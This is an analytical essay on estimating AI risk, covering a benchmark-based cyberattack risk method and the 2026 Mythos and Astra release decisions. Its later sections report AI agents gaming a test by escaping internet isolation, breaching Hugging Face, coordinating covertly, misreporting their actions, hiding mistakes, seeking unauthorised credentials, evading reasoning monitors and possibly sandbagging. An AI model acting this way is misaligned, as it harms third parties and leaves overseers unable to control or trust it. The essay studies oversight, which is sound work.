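The estimates with AI depend on two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which people had earned rewards. Neither tests persuasion, yet Cybench scores inform the estimates of ransom payments. Murray and colleagues concede that Cybench scores probably have little to do with ransom payments.

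Turning a score into a level of ability also loses information, because the method assumes that a model which can solve a hard task can solve every easier one. In the best BountyBench result used, the model solved five of 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The method adds these ranks to get 113, then finds the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks total no more than 113. The first 14 ranks total 105 and the first 15 total 120, so the method treats the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The model had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder tasks.

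A model might also do worse in tests than in use, because the testers miss a good technique or because the model hides its ability. Murray and colleagues point out that this would make every estimate too low, and could matter more than any other input.

The researchers defend benchmarks as inexpensive and repeatable. An experiment that compares people with and without AI gives more direct evidence, but only about models that exist at the time, whereas experts can consider a future model that solves a given task. This is a fair reason to start with benchmarks, but a weaker one for relying on only two. The researchers want later versions to combine several kinds of evidence for each factor.

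The scenarios assume that attackers have full use of the model, with no working safeguards. A developer deciding on a release would also need to estimate the chance that an attacker gets such access. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk estimate by this probability, but they left it out of their own estimates because determined attackers could already get past most safeguards.

### Agreement and calibration

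The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The experts' estimates can't be checked against the right answers, so Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. An expert who disagrees with eight colleagues has some reason to be less sure. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, which suggests that some experts were too confident or not confident enough. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the group's estimates were accurate.

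In a separate test, the researchers falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all 12 to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is good evidence that one specialist read the baseline carefully, but it is little evidence of how accurate the estimates with AI are, since nobody knows the correct values for those.

### Asking for the total directly

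A simpler method would be to describe the AI model to the experts and ask how much damage it would do in a year. They could then allow for things that the formula leaves out. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, the formula doubles the loss. But higher profits might also attract twice as many gangs, which would quadruple the loss, or firms might improve their defences and cancel most of the increase. The published risk models include neither reaction.

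Splitting the question up can also hide disagreement among experts. If they agree about every stage of an attack but not about the total, they must disagree about how the stages combine. The researchers have already decided that for them by choosing the formula.

Murray and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that a detailed model will miss some routes to harm that an expert's overall judgement might include, and that experts answering narrow questions may have different attacks in mind. But they reply that narrow questions are easier to answer and can show where people disagree, which stage holds attackers back and what further research would be most useful. These are good reasons to use the method to set priorities for defence and research. It is unclear whether the method also gives a more accurate total, because the project did not ask the same experts to estimate the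 total directly.

### Going out of date, and checking against incidents

Murray and colleagues designed the method so that a new model's score would produce a new estimate without another round of questions. This stops working once models solve the whole benchmark, because a better model then gets the same estimate as a worse one. Their "current" AI dates from October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a model might meet its highest threshold for cyberattacks, so the table's last column is probably a better guide to today's models than the one before it.

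The baseline also goes out of date. Much of its data is two or three years old, and costs change quickly. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell by nearly half between 2024 and 2025.

Such swings make it hard to test the models against incidents, and the researchers had not done so when they published. One of their ransomware models predicts substantially more attacks per gang once AI solves all of BountyBench, and they expect security companies to notice the increase. But if the simulated experts' most likely figures are right, attacks per gang would rise only from 200 to 250, which ordinary yearly variation could easily hide. A tenfold rise in losses would be easier to see, but the incidents of 2026 would still be hard to interpret, because AI abilities and attackers' habits have been changing together and victims rarely know what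 tools an attacker used.

The researchers also plan to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with hacking tasks. This would test the estimated chance of success more cleanly, but it could not test the estimated number of gangs.

### Beyond cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues believe the method could also cover biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but they do not claim it could cover job losses or other diffuse harms.

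For biological weapons, the absence of recent attacks sets only a loose upper limit on the baseline rate of attacks. By the rule of three, 20 years without an attack would rule out only rates above 15% a year. Luca Righetti starts from a hypothetical test result, such as a 10-point rise in the share of science students who could make a dangerous virus, and estimates how much more likely a man-made epidemic would become.

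The method fits loss of control less well, because that risk has no AI-free baseline for comparison and counting attackers makes little sense when the danger comes from the model itself.

### Updating the estimate during use

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose to estimate risk continuously once an AI system is in use. They treat risk as a hidden state, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. A monitoring program predicts how the system will behave, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimates for three possible sources of risk: the training data, the hardware and the model.

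A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the revision works. Suppose the monitor starts with a 10% belief that a model is in a high-risk state. A certain odd behaviour appears on 20% of days if it is, and on 2% of days if it is not. After one day with the behaviour, the belief becomes

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 53%.

Each source of risk has a budget, which is the most risk the operator will accept from it. If the estimate for the model exceeds its budget, the monitor might restrict or replace the model. The aim is to keep all three sources within budget over a set period with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

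This would deal with one weakness of SaferAI's method, because the estimate changes with the system. But the result still depends on the first estimate. If the monitor had started from 1% instead of 10%, the same odd behaviour would have raised the estimate to only about 9%. Banerjee and Raju would train the monitor on records that link behaviour to causes, but expect to have few at first. Their mathematical guarantees also assume that the monitor's probabilities are already well calibrated, which is hard to establish for a disaster that has never happened.

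Monitoring a system's behaviour is also a poor way to count attackers or measure the harm they do elsewhere. The monitor has to see the system's inputs and outputs and be able to intervene, so it could not track a criminal gang running a downloaded model on its own computers.

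## Release decisions in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra models

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide who could use a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. Both publicly justified their decisions with test results, limits on access and phrases such as "very low" risk, rather than an estimated yearly loss of the kind SaferAI calculates. Between the two decisions, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, which changed how both developers described their risks.

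### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report of the model's test results. In it, Anthropic described "a striking leap" over its previous best model on many benchmarks. WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card Findings* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated full network takeover built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

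The model also behaved better than its predecessors. *Overview*, part of an online summary of the system card, gives its rate of destructive actions as 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. Yet the same summary describes it as the Anthropic model with the greatest alignment risk, meaning the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions. Both can be true because, although the rate fell by a factor of about 30, the total risk would still rise if people gave the model ten times as much unsupervised work and each mistake did five times as much damage.

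Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing. Early members included Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. *Section 1* of the same summary attributes the restriction to the model's cyber abilities and says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. Limiting access was a sensible precaution because it reduces the number of potential attackers without anybody having to estimate that number. But because the policy did not require the restriction, outsiders could not have predicted this most important part of the decision from the company's written thresholds.

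Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider them a significant danger at this level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Three days later it clarified that some of its statements covered only alignment failures similar to those it had already found in Mythos Preview. This substantially qualifies those statements, because it leaves out failures nobody has thought of, a situation HSE would call ignorance.

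Anthropic also argued that its assessment would probably have caught the model if it were consistently pursuing its own goals. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, discussed how far to trust that argument. It suggested that such assessments aren't critical yet because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, much of the confidence comes from what people believed before the tests, as it does with aircraft software.

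The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* raises the question of consent. It compares the public to passengers on a plane rather than to climbers who choose to follow a guide up a mountain. HSE gives a similar reason for setting a stricter limit for a plant's neighbours than for its workers.

Anthropic (2026) widened access in June by releasing a successor in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with Fable 5 intended for general use. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that an older model answered a broad range of biological questions in place of Fable 5, and that users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

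On 25 June Anthropic corrected the new system card's summary, which had described the alignment risk as "low" where the main text said "very low". A few months later, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low", because incidents during cyber tests had made it less certain. Without numbers, nobody outside the company could tell how large this change was.

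### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best known of those incidents. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity. Roughly 700 agents, or separate running copies, took part, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*.

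The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they set up a shared message board and divided up the work. Many already had the right answers but kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a solution was found. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra work gained them nothing. A few agents declined to join in, and some objected to particular tactics.

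The agents obtained limited private data, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. That is a minor accident on a severity scale, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot". It resembles the near misses that reactor analysts used to estimate the frequency of meltdowns when few had occurred. To make a similar estimate from it, an analyst would need to know how often such tests run and how likely the remaining safeguards were to stop something worse.

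Earlier warning signs had not led OpenAI to stop the test runs. One OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet.

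Once developers searched their records, they found more incidents, including the breaches by Anthropic's models that Free Press Journal reported. In September OpenAI disclosed six more, the earliest from the previous October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. These included models hiding mistakes and looking for credentials they had no permission to use. OpenAI now aims to disclose simple cases within six business days. The companies' records had therefore looked clean partly because few people were looking for incidents, and the rule of three is unreliable when incidents go unrecorded.

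The models in the July tests ran without many of the protections in OpenAI's public products. In a test built after the incident, adding the ChatGPT software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This second finding is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI had used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitors, and a monitor tuned on one incident may do worse on the next.

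### Stricter reviews, and a second escape

OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks and by requiring safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. In research, where it is least sure how a model will behave, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Later stages depend more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

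On 20 September a research model in training got around the new isolation and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That delay is far shorter than 54 days, but about five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows if this alert counted as severe. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a central control that can stop research models within 35 seconds of an order, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

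The September escape is evidence that detection had improved and that containment could still fail. It was the second time in three months that relying on isolation alone would have been a mistake.

### Why OpenAI held back one Astra model and released the next

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a cyber rating of "Critical", the company's highest. It had announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out abilities at that level in the model, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

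Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not forbid release. The general version of GPT-6 Astra would help review code for security problems but refuse to write working attacks (The Indian Express, *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*). Approved testers got broader access. Other controls watched for unauthorised actions by the model itself, and OpenAI warned that they might also interrupt legitimate work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the White House had asked for no changes to the safety measures in its voluntary review.

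OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it on 28 September because of its behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported its actions. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that gives up less easily on hard tasks may also be less willing to stop where it should. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had earlier shown an extreme form of this persistence.

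OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, again with a Critical cyber rating. In an internal test, it exploited recently disclosed browser flaws to run its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, it solved none of the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. This result offers limited reassurance because OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on ability.

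OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. First, it had strengthened the safeguards. The model refuses more high-risk cyber requests by default, a smaller group gets the permissive version, and monitoring covers more of the model's work. OpenAI accepts that this makes the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Second, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, whereas GPT-6.1 had been more deceptive than its predecessor.

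OpenAI's bar therefore appears close to the behaviour of a model it had already released. This marginal comparison misses part of the change in risk, because a model that breaks rules as often as its predecessor but is better at breaking into computers can do more damage with each lapse.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also quotes some regressions from the system card. The new model was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work, which resembles one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1. It was less resistant to jailbreaks at first, and OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

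### GPT-6.2 Astra on an illustrative matrix

One risk from this release is that the model, during ordinary use, breaks into somebody's systems without being asked to. A regulator placing this risk on a matrix might use three severity categories.

- **Limited:** a breach like the one at Hugging Face, with some private data exposed and nobody hurt. This has happened.
- **Serious:** heavy losses or some deaths, up to the limits of the next category. The cyber tests make this credible.
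- **Catastrophic:** more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident, the line in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. No incident has come close, but a model that can break into well-protected systems might reach some whose failure would do this much harm.

For the likelihood, count the July incident as one breach a year without production safeguards. If the safeguards cut the rate a hundredfold, and ordinary use offers as many opportunities as testing did, the rate is 1 in 100 a year. If they cut it only tenfold, and ordinary use offers ten times as many opportunities, it is

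1 × 1/10 × 10 = once a year.

Suppose also that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 breaches turn serious, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 turn catastrophic. Everything here except the July incident and the hundredfold reduction is invented. The range for a catastrophe then runs from

1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million a year

to

1 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 a year.

The same arithmetic gives a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 for serious breaches. The catastrophic column of the matrix follows HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people, and the other limits are illustrative. The estimates cover the cells in bold.

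| Yearly frequency | Limited | Serious | Catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | **Tolerable** | Intolerable | Intolerable |
| 1 in 10 | **Tolerable** | **Intolerable** | Intolerable |
| 1 in 100 | **Broadly acceptable** | **Tolerable** | **Intolerable** |
| 1 in 1,000 | Broadly acceptable | **Tolerable** | **Intolerable** |
| 1 in 10,000 | Broadly acceptable | **Broadly acceptable** | **Tolerable** |
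| 1 in 100,000 | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | **Tolerable** |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | **Broadly acceptable** |

The estimates cover 12 cells spread across all three regions, so the matrix alone can't determine whether the risk is tolerable. Knowing how often the released model breaks into real systems would settle it. If it did so once in 100 years, serious breaches would happen at most once in 1,000 years and catastrophes at most once in 10,000, and no intolerable cells would remain. If it did so once a year, intolerable cells would remain in both columns.

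OpenAI can't measure a breach rate of 1 in 100 a year by waiting, since the rule of three would require 300 years without a breach. It could instead estimate the rate from the attempts its safeguards stop. If monitors recorded 20 attempts a year, and separate tests showed that 1 attempt in 2,000 gets through, the breach rate would be 1 in 100 a year. This works only if the monitors see nearly all the attempts, so the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading some monitors matters more than its cyber score.

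OpenAI's reasons for release mostly concern this same factor. Monitoring, isolation and alignment training should make breaches rarer, and OpenAI argues that together they are good enough, but it doesn't give a breach rate. Whether that argument is enough depends on who has the burden of proof, as with the refinery's new valve. The middle of the catastrophic range, 1 in 10,000, is tolerable, but its upper end is not.

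The matrix covers only unprompted breaches. Misuse by criminals who get past the model's refusals would need a separate matrix, and OpenAI's tighter access rules mainly target those criminals. The matrix also leaves out a slower danger that OpenAI describes, in which a model corrupts research that later safety decisions depend on. It doesn't count the benefit to defenders who use the model to find flaws before attackers do.

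### Critics of OpenAI's evidence

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting its regressions plainly, but doubts that the tests are still very informative. He argues that if a model increasingly recognises tests, a steady score probably hides worse behaviour. He also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra deliberately underperformed on some biological tests. Outside evaluators disagreed about the model's biological abilities, and one found large improvements where OpenAI's results suggested little progress. His suspicion is hard to confirm because a model that underperforms on purpose can get the same score as one that is simply weak.

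OpenAI accepts part of the wider criticism. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is to spend four months on questions including whether OpenAI would detect a model that was secretly working against it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

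In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the arrangement fulfils a commitment made to the White House. It was also of limited value for the decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra, because the model came out the day after the agreements were signed.

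### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on general release of new frontier models, which he said would last until the company's misuse filters improve. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later ones more capable. Eadicicco reports that Amodei called the delays costly and said no particular safety problem had prompted the six-week training delay.

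Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when its filters are good enough. The post notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the products that mattered most to that quarter's sales arrived on time. The post still accepts that the company moved the training date, because Anthropic had mentioned a similar delay in its IPO filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

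Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic will give up sales for safety. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that careful operation solves most problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the far more capable systems it is racing to build.

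Amodei wants the law to require testing by government agencies or other outsiders, and to extend risk assessments to models that companies use only internally. Such testing could address the complaint that nobody can check a pause, if Anthropic told the testers in advance how well its filters had to work before it resumed releases.
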